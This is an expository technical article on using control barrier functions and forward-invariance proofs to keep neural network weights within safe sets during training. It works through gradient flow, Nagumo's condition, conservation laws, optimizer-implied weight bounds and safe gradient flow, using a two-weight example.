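# Formal invariance and safe-set guarantees for neural network training

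## Training as a dynamical system, and what it means for a set of weights to be invariant

A neural network is a function whose output depends on its input and on a long list of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training starts from an initial list, usually a random one, and changes it in small steps until the network does its task well. The list can be treated as a single point in a space with one dimension per weight, and training moves that point. This makes training a dynamical system, which is a state together with a rule for how the state changes with time.

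Control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering dynamical systems, mainly uses barrier functions to prove that a system's state never leaves a given region. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016), for example, uses them to keep a simulated car at a safe distance from the one ahead and between its lane markers. Researchers working on formal invariance for training study whether the same kind of proof can confine a network's weights as they change, and thereby its behaviour. Few published works attempt this directly. Most of the relevant theorems come from control or optimization, where their assumptions are often easier to meet than for a neural network.

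### Gradient descent and gradient flow

Four components define a training run, as Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, set them out. The architecture is the network f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ stands for all the weights. The data are pairs of inputs and desired outputs. The task is a number L(θ), the loss, which measures how badly the network with weights θ does on the data. Last comes the learning rule, and the simplest one is gradient descent:

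θ(new) = θ − η∇L(θ)

The gradient ∇L(θ) lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. A small enough step against the gradient lowers the loss, and the learning rate η sets the step size.

This rule is fully known, and anyone who runs the training can record every weight, gradient and loss value. Simon and colleagues therefore attribute the difficulty to complexity. The motion is nonlinear, and the many weights all affect one another. Nobody can write down a formula for where the weights of a realistic network will be after a million steps, so a useful proof that they stay within a set can't depend on having such a formula.

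Most of the theory below concerns continuous motion, so it applies to an idealized version of gradient descent, gradient flow, in which the steps shrink to nothing and the weights glide:

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ)

In gradient flow, the velocity of the weights is minus the gradient of the loss, and k steps of gradient descent with step size η correspond to a training time of kη. *Continuous vs. Discrete Optimization of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) proves, for a class of deep networks and a sufficiently small η, that the first k steps of gradient descent stay within a chosen distance of gradient flow up to time kη. With the step sizes used in practice, the match is often poor. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) describe gradient flow as the standard continuous-time model of gradient descent, but show that gradient descent stops following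 it once the loss surface curves too sharply for the step size, which is typical in deep learning. Applying a theorem about gradient flow to real training therefore takes extra work.

Two weights are enough to see most of the ideas at work. Take the network f(x) = abx, which multiplies its input first by b and then by a, and train it to double its input. A suitable loss is

L(a, b) = ½(ab − 2)²

which is zero wherever ab = 2. Those points form a hyperbola, so the best weights are a whole curve of pairs: (1, 2) does as well as (√2, √2). Losses that depend on two weights only through their product are a common minimal model of training. *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) analyses the general form f(xy), and *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (2022) reports experiments with products of two or more scalar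 weights. The target of 2 and the calculations with it below are illustrations and come from neither paper.

Differentiating the loss gives the gradient flow:

da/dt = −(ab − 2)b
db/dt = −(ab − 2)a

While both weights are positive and their product is below 2, both grow. If they start at a = b = 1, they stay equal and the trajectory has a formula, ab = 2/(1 + e^(−4t)), which rises from 1 towards 2.

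### Safe sets and Nagumo's condition

Suppose someone wants the weights to stay small. One way to write this down is with a function h of the weights that is positive where the constraint holds with room to spare, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The safe set is then every θ with h(θ) ≥ 0. For the two-weight network, take

h(a, b) = R² − a² − b²

so that the safe set is a disc of radius R around the origin (a ball, when there are more weights).

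A set is forward invariant if every trajectory that starts in it stays in it at all later times. A single training run that starts in the set and leaves it therefore disproves invariance, but one run that stays is not enough to prove it.

The Japanese mathematician Mitio Nagumo found the basic test in 1942, in a German-language paper that Menner and Lavretsky (2024), in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*, have put into English. In words: at every point of the boundary, the velocity must not point outward. In symbols, a set of the form h ≥ 0 is forward invariant if and only if

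dh/dt ≥ 0 wherever h = 0

By the chain rule, dh/dt is the inner product of ∇h with the velocity. Under gradient flow, this equals −∇h·∇L. The invariance condition applies only at the boundary, so checking it requires knowing the velocity there but not where any trajectory goes. According to the history in *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019), other mathematicians rediscovered the result around 1970, and it came up again in the 2000s, when researchers verifying hybrid systems (systems that mix continuous motion with sudden switches) arrived at what they called barrier certificates.

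This form of the theorem requires two assumptions, which *On the Properties of Optimal-Decay Control Barrier Functions* (Ong, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) states explicitly. The velocity must be locally Lipschitz, meaning that near any point it changes by at most a constant times the distance moved, and ∇h must not vanish on the boundary. For each assumption, a one-variable example shows what goes wrong when it fails.

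A trajectory can leave a set even when the velocity at the boundary does not point outward. This happens for the set x ≤ 0 and the motion dx/dt = √|x|. The velocity is zero at the boundary x = 0, so the constant solution x = 0 stays in the set, but x = t²/4 also solves the equation from the same point and leaves at once. More than one solution can start there because √|x| is infinitely steep at zero and therefore not Lipschitz. Nagumo's "admissible" sets guarantee that at least one solution from each point remains inside for a while, and he needs a Lipschitz-type bound to conclude that all of them do.

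The test can wrongly pass when the gradient of h is zero at the boundary. For example, the set x ≤ 0 can be described by h = −x³ ≥ 0. If x increases at constant speed 1, it crosses zero and leaves the set, but dh/dt = −3x² is zero at the boundary, so the test passes.

The disc has neither problem. Its gradient is zero only at the centre, and the velocity of the two-weight flow is a polynomial. Nagumo's test therefore gives a definite answer:

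dh/dt = −2a(da/dt) − 2b(db/dt) = 4ab(ab − 2)

This is negative exactly when ab lies between 0 and 2. Now let R² = 3. The point a = b = √1.5 is on the boundary, its product is ab = 1.5, and

dh/dt = 4 × 1.5 × (−0.5) = −3

so the flow crosses the boundary outward and the disc is not forward invariant. The run that starts at a = b = 1, well inside, gets to this point at time (ln 3)/4, or about 0.27, and then continues to a = b = √2. It has to leave if it is to fit the data: any pair with ab = 2 has a² + b² ≥ 4, so no perfect solution lies in the disc.

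Enlarging the disc does not make it invariant under plain gradient flow on this loss. With R² = 4.25, the disc contains the solution a = b = √2, and the flow points inward where the boundary crosses the line a = b. But the boundary also contains the point (2, ½), where ab = 1 and dh/dt = −4, so the flow points outward there. The same happens at every radius, because a circle around the origin always has points near the axes where ab is positive and small.

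When real networks are trained, the weights can leave a set that seems a natural candidate for invariance. Cohen and colleagues consider the "stable region", the weights at which the sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss in any direction, is at most 2/η. Above that value, a simple quadratic model of the loss predicts that gradient descent will oscillate with growing swings. In their run of a Vision Transformer (an image-recognition network) on part of the CIFAR-10 image collection, with η = 0.01, the sharpness reached the threshold of 200 by around step 2,900 and passed it. The oscillations grew and the loss rose for a while, then the sharpness fell back below the threshold. Because the weights repeatedly left the region and returned in this way, the region is not forward invariant.

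### The barrier inequality

Nagumo's condition constrains a trajectory only at the boundary of the safe set. The simplest way to extend it inward is to require dh/dt ≥ 0 throughout the set. Older barrier methods did this, but Ames and colleagues objected in their 2016 paper that it is needlessly strict, since h could then never decrease. A run starting near the centre of the disc would have to stay near the centre, even though it could safely move farther out.

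The modern condition lets h decrease, but more slowly the less of it is left:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

for some constant α > 0. A function h that satisfies this at every point of the safe set is a barrier function. The proof that it works takes two lines. Multiply h by e^(αt) and differentiate along a trajectory:

d/dt (e^(αt) h) = e^(αt) (dh/dt + αh) ≥ 0

The product never decreases, so it is always at least its starting value h(0), and therefore

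h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt)

The right-hand side shrinks but stays positive for all time, so a trajectory that starts strictly inside the set never touches the boundary. The proof doesn't require solving for the trajectory, which may have billions of dimensions, because it only compares a single number, h, with an exponential. The bound also gives a margin. If h(0) = 1 and α = 0.1, then h is still at least about 0.37 after a run of length 10.

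The constant α limits how fast the weights may approach the edge. The smaller α is, the earlier they must slow down. Ames and colleagues trace the special case α = 1 to earlier work on set invariance, and *Exponential-Condition-Based Barrier Certificate Generation for Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems* (2013) studies how the choice of constant affects how conservative an exponential condition is. The general definition replaces αh with an increasing function of h that is zero at h = 0, though *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (2026) notes that the linear version is the most common choice.

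No choice of α rescues the disc with R² = 3. Along the line a = b the inequality needs the following values:

| ab | h | dh/dt | smallest α that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −4 | 4 |
| 1.25 | 0.5 | −3.75 | 7.5 |
| 1.4 | 0.2 | −3.36 | 16.8 |
| 1.49 | 0.02 | −3.04 | 152 |
| 1.5 | 0 | −3 | none |

The flow hardly slows down as h approaches zero, so the required α grows without bound. The usual remedy in control theory is to add an adjustable input that pushes the state back when necessary, which turns the barrier function into a control barrier function. *Control Barrier Function Based Design of Gradient Flows for Constrained Nonlinear Programming* (2022) does this for gradient flow.

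How much stronger is the barrier inequality than Nagumo's condition? For a bounded safe set, hardly at all. Ong and colleagues restate a known converse: if the sets where h exceeds a given level are all closed and bounded, and the two earlier assumptions hold, then a forward invariant set always has h as a barrier function in the general sense. For unbounded sets there is a gap, and the two-weight network happens to show it. Let h = 2 − ab, so that the safe set contains the weights whose product has not overshot the target. A short calculation gives

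dh/dt = −(a² + b²)h

Since dh/dt is zero when h = 0, Nagumo's condition holds and gradient flow never crosses the boundary. But at a = 1000, b = 0.001, h is 1 and dh/dt is about minus a million, and it is even more negative further out along the curve h = 1. No fixed α satisfies the barrier condition at all these points, and neither does any other function of h alone. Ong and colleagues let the permitted rate of decay depend on the state as well, and a² + b² is such a rate here. This makes the barrier condition exactly equivalent to Nagumo's, whether or not the set is bounded.

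If the inequality holds in the whole space, including outside the safe set, the exponential bound follows without any condition on ∇h, so one of Nagumo's assumptions can be dropped. Konda, Ames and Coogan (2019) build their theory in *Characterizing Safety* on comparisons of this kind, and consider the removal of regularity assumptions on h a considerable benefit. The flat function h = −x³ from above shows why this is plausible. It passes the boundary test only because its gradient is zero there, but just inside the boundary it violates dh/dt ≥ −αh for every α, so the stronger condition correctly rejects it.

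### Training time and network depth

There is a second process in a neural network that people describe with differential equations, and the literature on it uses much of the same vocabulary. When an input enters a trained network, each layer transforms it and hands the result to the next. These intermediate values are the activations. In a residual network, a common design in which each layer adds a correction to what it receives, the activations z obey

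z(next layer) = z + f(z)

*Understanding the Theoretical Foundations of Deep Neural Networks through Differential Equations* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys work that treats this as one step of Euler's method, a numerical method for following a continuous motion. A neural ODE takes the continuous limit of these steps and computes its output by solving a differential equation, with network depth as the time variable.

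Gradient descent is also Euler's method, applied to gradient flow with step size η. It updates the weights, whereas a forward pass updates the activations, but the two update rules look alike, so it is easy to mistake a theorem about one for a theorem about the other. In the two-weight network with a = 2 and b = ½, for example, the input x = 3 produces activations of 3, 1.5 and 3 in turn and leaves the weights unchanged. Training from the same weights moves them with velocity da/dt = 0.5 and db/dt = 2, regardless of any input the network later receives.

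Zhao and colleagues cover applications of barrier certificates to the first kind of motion. Such a proof can show that activations stay within limits as they pass through a network with given weights. It does not guarantee anything about the weights after the next training step, which changes the network. Below, "training dynamics" means the motion of the weights and t means training time, except where the subject is explicitly a neural ODE.

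### What a proof of invariance would establish

The word "safe" in "safe set" has a narrow meaning. Ames and colleagues trace it to Leslie Lamport's 1977 work on program correctness, where safety means that "bad" things do not happen, and somebody has to specify beforehand which things are bad. Ong and colleagues accordingly distinguish the set of states that satisfy the desired constraint from the forward invariant set. An invariance proof is useful for safety only if the forward invariant set lies within the set that satisfies the constraint.

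Constraints on a neural network usually concern its outputs, so a claim about weights has to be translated into a claim about outputs. Suppose some corrected version of training did keep the two weights in the disc with R² = 3. Since |ab| can never exceed (a² + b²)/2, the output would never exceed 1.5 times the input in size. This proves the specification "never more than double the input" for every input and at every moment of training. Staying in the same set also proves that the network always violates the specification "within 10 per cent of 2x" (except at x = 0), because the lowest loss in the disc is 0.125, at ab = 1.5. The translation takes one line for two weights, but for a large network it is a hard problem in its own right.

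A network can meet its specification and still be unsafe in use. If the output abx sets the dose of a drug, 1.5 times the input may be too much for a particular patient, and we can't determine that from any bound on a² + b².

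## Bounds on the weights that standard training already has

Plain gradient flow carries the two-weight network out of the disc a² + b² ≤ 3, but it never leaves certain other sets. Several optimizers popular for large models also have invariant sets. These guarantees follow from the training rule and need no added barrier, but they vary widely in how much they limit the trained function.

### The loss as a barrier function

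Along gradient flow, the chain rule gives

dL/dt = ∇L·(dθ/dt) = −‖∇L‖²

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The right-hand side is never positive, so the loss never rises. Now pick any level c and let h = c − L. Then dh/dt = ‖∇L‖² ≥ 0 everywhere, so h meets the barrier inequality for every α > 0. The weights with L ≤ c, known as a sublevel set of the loss, therefore form a forward invariant set. (With finite steps the loss can rise, as it did for a while in the Vision Transformer run described above.)

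A sublevel set can be unbounded. The two-weight network has a loss of ½ at a = b = 1, and the set L ≤ ½ is the region where ab lies between 1 and 3, which includes points such as (1000, 0.002). Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, describe the same problem for deep networks with activations such as ReLU, the function max(z, 0). Multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number and dividing another layer's by the same number leaves the output unchanged, so arbitrarily large weights can have a low loss.

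The sublevel set limits the outputs on the training data only on average, and it doesn't limit them on other inputs. If the loss is the mean of ½(error)² over N examples, then L ≤ c allows an error of up to √(2Nc) on any one example. With 10,000 examples and a loss of 0.01, a single output could be wrong by 14.

The falling loss also limits how far the weights can travel. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, use the argument as a step in a longer proof. The distance moved by time T is at most the length of the path, which is the integral of the speed ‖∇L‖. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds this by √T times the square root of the integral of ‖∇L‖², and that last integral is exactly the loss lost so far:

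distance ≤ √(T(L(0) − L(T))) ≤ √(T·L(0))

The second step needs a non-negative loss. One consequence is that the weights can't run off to infinity in finite time.

The bound can be fairly tight for short runs. From a = b = 1, the edge of the disc with R² = 3 is √3 − √2 ≈ 0.318 away, and √(T/2) reaches that value at T ≈ 0.20. The bound therefore proves that the run is still in the disc at time 0.20, and the run actually leaves at 0.27. The bound is much weaker for long runs. A ten-class image classifier that starts by guessing evenly has a cross-entropy loss of ln 10 ≈ 2.3. After a million steps with η = 0.01, T is 10,000 and the bound on the distance is 152. Spread evenly over a million weights, that is 0.15 each, several times the typical starting size of a weight in a layer with 1,000 inputs (around 0.03).

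### Conservation laws

Knowing the product ab doesn't settle how large a and b are. The missing information is a² − b², and gradient flow never changes it:

d/dt (a² − b²) = −2(ab − 2)ab + 2(ab − 2)ab = 0

Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2023), in *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow*, use this two-weight network as their simplest example of a conservation law, a quantity that stays constant under gradient flow whatever the training data. Since

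(a² + b²)² = (a² − b²)² + 4(ab)²

the starting weights determine exactly how large the final weights will be. Take the disc with R² = 5. The run from (1, 1) has a² − b² = 0 and ends at ab = 2, where a² + b² = √16 = 4, so it stays inside. The run from (2, 0.5) has a² − b² = 3.75 and ends at √(3.75² + 16) ≈ 5.48. It leaves the disc when ab reaches about 1.65. Both runs begin with ab = 1, so they compute the same function at the start and again at the end, and no measurement of the outputs could have told them apart.

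A run that starts with ab strictly between 0 and 2 stays inside this disc forever if a² − b² is between −3 and 3, and otherwise it eventually leaves. Anyone can check this condition before training begins.

The law generalizes because rescaling does. Let u be the vector of weights going into a hidden ReLU neuron and v the vector of weights coming out. Multiplying u by a positive number and dividing v by it does not change the loss. Differentiating that statement gives u·∇ᵤL = v·∇ᵥL, where the two gradients are with respect to u and v, and hence

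d/dt (‖u‖² − ‖v‖²) = −2(u·∇ᵤL − v·∇ᵥL) = 0

Du and colleagues proved this for every hidden neuron of a feedforward network with linear or ReLU-type activations, using a generalized derivative to handle the kink in ReLU. Summing over the neurons in a layer shows that the difference between the squared norms of adjacent weight matrices stays constant during training. The usual random initializations make these differences small, which Du and colleagues suggest is why all the layers in many trained networks have similar norms.

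If no activation separates two layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂, a stronger law holds: every entry of W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂ is constant. The difference matters for safety because the ReLU law doesn't keep the weights bounded, even when combined with a falling loss. Consider two ReLU neurons that both have incoming weight k, one with outgoing weight k and the other with −k. Their contributions cancel for every input and each neuron is balanced, so neither the loss nor the conservation laws limit k. In a linear network, the matrix law does limit k, because an off-diagonal entry of the constant matrix equals 2k². Du and colleagues use this law to bound the weights of two-layer linear networks. Among nearly balanced weights, the loss grows without limit as the weights do, so a bounded loss implies bounded weights.

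Marcotte and colleagues proved that two-layer ReLU networks have no undiscovered laws that would close the gap. A quantity is constant for every data set only if its gradient is perpendicular to every training gradient that some data set can produce. To count the independent laws, they counted the directions that remain after excluding these gradients and any further directions the weights can reach by following different gradients in turn. Apart from degenerate weights, a two-layer ReLU network without biases (constant terms added to the neurons' inputs) has exactly one independent law per hidden neuron. A network with 100 inputs, 1,000 hidden neurons and 10 outputs therefore has 1,000 laws for 110,000 weights. For deeper networks, they found no new laws in the selected examples they computed, but did not prove that none exist.

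*Transformative or Conservative?* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2025) extends the list to the components of modern networks. In a transformer's attention layer, which lets positions in a text influence one another, QQᵀ − KKᵀ is constant, where the matrices Q and K determine which positions attend to which. Adding a residual connection around a block does not change the block's conservation laws.

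All of this assumes gradient flow, and changing the optimizer usually destroys the conservation laws. *Keep the Momentum* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2024) proves that with momentum, which makes each update depend on past gradients as well as the present one, two-layer ReLU networks have no conservation law and linear ones usually have fewer. The 2025 paper also covers a simplified version of Adam, a very common optimizer, in which each weight moves at constant speed in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. For the two-weight network, the conserved quantity is then |a| − |b| instead of a² − b². The run from (2, 0.5) keeps a − b = 1.5 and ends at a² + b² = 1.5² + 4 = 6.25, farther from the origin than under gradient flow. For larger linear networks, Marcotte and colleagues found no surviving law in their computations. Weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights, has a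 milder effect. Under gradient flow with decay rate λ, a² − b² shrinks like e^(−2λt), so the layers become more balanced over time.

Conservation laws alone do not restrict the function a network learns. For any value of a² − b² and any target slope, some pair (a, b) gives both. The laws only determine which of many equivalent sets of weights represents the function.

### Wide networks that barely move

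A very wide network can fit its training data while its weights stay close to where they started. The reason is that, near the starting weights θ₀, a network's output is approximately linear in the weights:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

Here ∇f is the gradient with respect to the weights. Chizat and colleagues call training lazy when the real network and this linear approximation follow nearly the same path throughout training. The inner products of ∇f at pairs of inputs form the neural tangent kernel. This kernel hardly changes during lazy training, which amounts to fitting a linear model with fixed features.

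Laziness comes from the scale of the output. Suppose the two-weight network is changed to f(x) = γ(ab − 1)x, where γ is a fixed scale factor, and training starts at a = b = 1, where the output is zero. The network doubles its input when ab = 1 + 2/γ. To reach that point, the weights must move a distance of 1.04 when γ = 1, but only 0.014 when γ = 100.

For squared error, the general bound on the radius uses four quantities. J is the matrix of derivatives of the unscaled training outputs with respect to the weights, taken at the start. Its smallest singular value σ must be positive, which requires at least as many weights as there are training outputs. K is the Lipschitz constant of those derivatives (how fast they can change as the weights move), and E is the initial error. The proof is itself an invariance argument:

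- While the weights are within r = σ/(2K) of the start, the derivatives stay close enough to J for the error to shrink exponentially.
- The speed of the weights is at most a constant times the error, so it has an exponentially shrinking bound too. Integrating it gives a total distance of at most 8‖J‖E/(γσ²).
- If that total is less than r, the weights never get to the edge of the ball, and the assumption in the first step never fails.

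In the two-weight network this works for γ above 16. At γ = 100, r is 0.71 and the bound on the distance is 0.11, about eight times the true value.

In a wide network, the number of neurons can play the same role as γ. Suppose a two-layer network multiplies the sum of its m hidden neurons' contributions by 1/√m. By the estimates that Chizat and colleagues give for such networks, r grows like √m, while the distance bound stays roughly constant as long as σ does not shrink, so the condition holds easily for large m. If the factor is 1/m instead, both r and the distance bound grow like √m, and extra width does not help.

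Standard initialization also leads to the lazy regime if every layer grows without limit, so one might expect large practical networks to be covered. Chizat and colleagues tested this on the CIFAR-10 images with two common image classifiers, VGG-11 and a residual network, after widening them by factors of 8 and 7. They trained each one normally and again with an output scale of ten million, which forces it to be lazy:

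| Network | Test accuracy, normal training | Test accuracy, lazy training |
|---|---|---|
| Wide VGG-11 | 89.7% | 61.7% |
| Wide residual network | 91.0% | 56.7% |

Linear methods with features fixed in advance had reached 82 to 84 per cent on the same task, so the lazy networks did worse than these too. The large gap between the lazy and normally trained networks implies that the latter were far from lazy, even though they were much wider than usual. In normal training the hidden neurons change which patterns they respond to, which the linear approximation can't represent because its features are fixed. Chizat and colleagues added these experiments, on small image classifiers, in the expanded 2019 version of their paper. The conflict is general, though, because a proof that depends on the features staying fixed can't cover a network that succeeds by learning new ones.

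Where the ball does apply, it restricts the function on new inputs as well as on the training data. If the gradient of the output with respect to the weights has length at most M throughout the ball, then no output can change by more than M times the radius. But a small radius can still allow a large change in behaviour. At γ = 100, the gradient in the two-weight example has length about 141 for the input x = 1, so moving the weights by 0.014 is enough to change the output from 0 to 2, which is the full change the task requires.

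### Weight decay with bounded updates

Weight decay subtracts a small fraction of each weight at every step. For gradient descent, as *Cautious Weight Decay* (2025) notes, this is the same as adding a penalty on the squared size of the weights to the loss. Under gradient flow the penalized loss L + (λ/2)‖θ‖² never rises, so for a non-negative L

‖θ(t)‖² ≤ ‖θ(0)‖² + 2L(0)/λ

This bounds the sublevel sets. For the two-weight network started at (1, 1) with λ = 0.1, it keeps a² + b² below 12.

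The bound gets stronger, and its proof simpler, when the optimizer limits the size of its own updates. Lion, an optimizer that researchers found by automated search, uses only the sign of a running average of gradients. *Convergence Analysis of the Lion Optimizer in Centralized and Distributed Settings* (2025) writes its rule for each weight θᵢ as

θᵢ(new) = θᵢ − η(uᵢ + λθᵢ)

where uᵢ is +1 or −1 (or 0, if the average is exactly zero). If ηλ ≤ 1, then |θᵢ(new)| is at most (1 − ηλ)|θᵢ| + η. Subtracting 1/λ from both sides gives

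|θᵢ(new)| − 1/λ ≤ (1 − ηλ)(|θᵢ| − 1/λ)

So a weight that starts with |θᵢ| ≤ 1/λ never exceeds that limit. If a weight starts above the limit, each step multiplies its excess by at most 1 − ηλ. With h = 1/λ − |θᵢ|, the inequality becomes h(new) ≥ (1 − ηλ)h, which is the discrete-time barrier inequality with α = λ.

The derivation does not use the loss, so the bound holds for finite steps, random batches, activations with kinks and even wrong gradients. This makes it the most robust guarantee that standard training offers. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, prove it for any norm, provided that no update has norm greater than 1. Chen, Li and Liu (2025), in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, allow updates of norm up to b, which changes the bound to b/λ.

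Chen and colleagues apply this to Muon, a newer optimizer that treats each layer's weights as a matrix. Muon takes a running average of the gradient matrix and sets all its non-zero singular values to 1. The update then has a spectral norm (the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector) of at most 1, so every weight matrix that starts with a spectral norm of at most 1/λ stays within that limit. In practice Muon approximates the update with a polynomial, so b may differ slightly from 1. Chen and colleagues also prove that, for smooth losses and suitably shrinking steps, Muon converges to points that satisfy the first-order conditions for minimizing the loss within the ball.

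*LionMuon* (2026) rewrites the step as a weighted average of the current weights and a point on the boundary of the allowed set, with coefficients 1 − ηλ and ηλ. The set is convex, so if the current weights are in it, the average is too. This is the Frank–Wolfe method, a classical algorithm for constrained optimization, and *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) credits Sfyraki and Wang with making the connection for Muon in 2025. The LionMuon optimizer alternates between Lion and Muon steps. No entry of a matrix can exceed its spectral norm, so Muon's ball lies inside Lion's box and both kinds of step keep the weights in the box. But a Lion step can move the weights out of the ball, because an n × n matrix with entries of ±1 can have a spectral norm as large as n.

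The decay term helps limit the weights in these methods. *Muown* (Lion, Hübler and colleagues, 2026) reports that without it, spectral norms drift upward during training with Muon, and traces the drift to the growing length of the weight matrices' rows.

AdamW, the version of Adam with this kind of weight decay, is harder to bound. It divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. The settings β₁ and β₂ determine roughly how many recent steps each average covers. If β₁ = β₂, no update exceeds 1 and the box |θᵢ| ≤ 1/λ is invariant. With the defaults, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, the averages cover roughly 10 and 1,000 steps. When a gradient suddenly grows, the numerator therefore grows faster than the denominator, and the update can exceed 1.

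Xie and Li trained a small two-layer transformer on the Penn Treebank text collection, with λ = 1 and λ = 2. The largest weight eventually came within the bound 1/λ when β₁ = β₂, and also when β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, but not with the default settings. Their main theorem covers unequal settings with β₁ ≤ β₂, but only for the end point. If AdamW converges when trained on the full data set, with step sizes that never increase and have an infinite sum, the limit lies in the box. *Cautious Weight Decay* notes that the general analysis behind Lion and Muon does not establish convergence for AdamW.

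A weaker invariant box survives even with the defaults. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that no update can exceed

(1 − β₁)/√((1 − β₂)(1 − β₁²/β₂)) ≈ 7.3

and the rule for updates of size b then keeps every weight within 7.3/λ. This calculation is an illustration and does not come from Xie and Li's paper.

These boxes are very large compared with the weights of real networks. With λ = 0.1, Lion's rule allows every weight to reach 10, and the box for default AdamW extends to 73. Many runs never come near the edge. *Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* (2024) proves that if the weights start within half the limit, and ηλ is at most 1/(2K) in a run of K steps, then no weight exceeds three quarters of the limit. This follows from the inequality for h, which implies that at least half of the initial gap to the boundary remains after K steps. A run of 10,000 steps with η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1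 meets the condition. In such a run, a weight that starts at zero can't get beyond 2.6, even if every update pushes it in the same direction.

The bound on the weights limits the outputs less tightly as the network gets larger and deeper. In the two-weight network, λ = 0.1 permits ab = 100, so the output could be 100 times the input when the target is twice the input. For a ReLU network, the product of the layers' spectral norms is a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the output can change per unit change of input. Muon at λ = 0.1 allows each layer a spectral norm of up to 10, so the product can reach ten billion for ten layers. Lion's box is looser still, since a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with entries of size 10 can have a spectral norm of 10,000.

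Increasing λ tightens the bound, but a large enough λ prevents the network from doing its task. With λ = 0.82, a sign-based optimizer that starts in its box keeps both weights of the two-weight network below 1.22. The weights therefore stay inside the disc with R² = 3, which plain gradient flow could not guarantee. However, ab also stays below 1.49, so the network cannot learn to double its input.

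## Correcting the gradient with a control barrier function

Lion and Muon keep the weights in a bounded set, but the optimizer determines the set's shape. Confining the weights to a set we choose requires changing the training rule. Control theory has a standard method for finding the smallest change that keeps the weights in that set.

It starts from a system whose velocity depends linearly on an adjustable input u:

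dx/dt = F(x) + G(x)u

Here F is the motion without any input, and the matrix G translates the input into velocity. Control theorists call such a system control-affine. A function h is a control barrier function (CBF) for the set h ≥ 0 if, for some α > 0, every state in the set has at least one permitted input u with

∇h·(F + Gu) ≥ −αh

This is the same barrier inequality, but the control input can now help satisfy it. If a controller always picks an input that satisfies the inequality, and the resulting velocity is locally Lipschitz, then the earlier proof applies and the set is forward invariant.

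For a physical machine it can be hard to find a CBF. A car's brakes have limited force, so a car that is close to an obstacle and moving fast may have no input that saves it. Training is more forgiving, because a programmer can add any vector to the update:

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ) + u

Setting u = ∇L freezes the weights, and zero velocity satisfies the inequality everywhere in the safe set. Every differentiable h is therefore a CBF for gradient flow, and the problem is to find a correction that interferes with training less than freezing does. With momentum, the correction can change only the acceleration of the weights, so it can no longer stop them instantly. *Accelerated Safe Gradient Flow* (Gao and Martínez, 2026) uses a second-order barrier for that case.

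### The closest safe velocity

Ahmed Allibhoy and Jorge Cortés, in *Control Barrier Function Based Design of Gradient Flows for Constrained Nonlinear Programming*, choose the velocity v that is closest to −∇L among those that satisfy the barrier inequality:

minimize ½‖v + ∇L‖² subject to ∇h·v ≥ −αh

They call the resulting motion safe gradient flow. With a single constraint, the solution has a formula. If v = −∇L already satisfies the inequality, no correction is necessary. Otherwise the permitted velocities form a half-space that does not contain −∇L, and the shortest way into it runs along ∇h. So v = −∇L + λ∇h for some λ > 0, and the shortest correction only just satisfies the inequality:

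−∇h·∇L + λ‖∇h‖² = −αh

Solving for λ and combining the two cases gives

v = −∇L + λ∇h, with λ = max(0, (∇h·∇L − αh)/‖∇h‖²)

In the two-weight network, plain gradient flow leaves the disc a² + b² ≤ 3 at a = b = √1.5. At that point h = 0, ∇h·∇L = 3 and ‖∇h‖² = 12, so λ = 0.25. The gradient step −∇L is (0.61, 0.61) and the correction λ∇h is (−0.61, −0.61). They cancel, so training stops there, at a loss of 0.125, the lowest in the disc.

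The correction sets in before the weights reach the edge. With α = 1 and a start at a = b = 1, λ is 0.375 at once and reduces the velocity of each weight from 1 to 0.25. The product then follows

ab = 1.5 − 0.5e^(−t)

and h = e^(−t), so the run approaches the boundary without ever touching it.

For a disc or ball, ∇h = −2θ, so the correction is −2λθ, which is weight decay at rate 2λ. The rate is recalculated at every moment and is zero when the weights are in no danger of leaving the set. Weight decay at a constant rate of 0.5 would take a run starting at (1, 1) to the same end point, but it would not make the disc invariant. At the boundary point (1.618, 0.618), where ab = 1, constant decay gives dh/dt = −1, so the weights move out of the disc.

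### Several constraints at once

With constraints h₁, …, hₘ, the velocity has to satisfy one barrier inequality for each. Finding the closest such velocity is a quadratic program, meaning that one minimizes a quadratic function subject to linear inequalities. Its solution has the form

v = −∇L + λ₁∇h₁ + … + λₘ∇hₘ

where no λᵢ is negative, and λᵢ can be positive only if the i-th inequality holds with equality.

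Correcting for constraints one at a time can give a different velocity from the quadratic program, which handles them together. If we add the limit b ≤ 1 to the disc, the point (√2, 1) is at the limit of both constraints and has the lowest loss of any point in the set with positive weights. The plain velocity there is (0.59, 0.83). Correcting for the disc alone gives (−0.20, 0.28), which would take b above 1. Setting the second component to zero then gives (−0.20, 0), which satisfies both constraints but moves the weights away from the optimum and raises the loss. The quadratic program finds λ₁ ≈ 0.21 and λ₂ ≈ 0.41, and the resulting correction cancels the gradient exactly, so the weights stay where they are.

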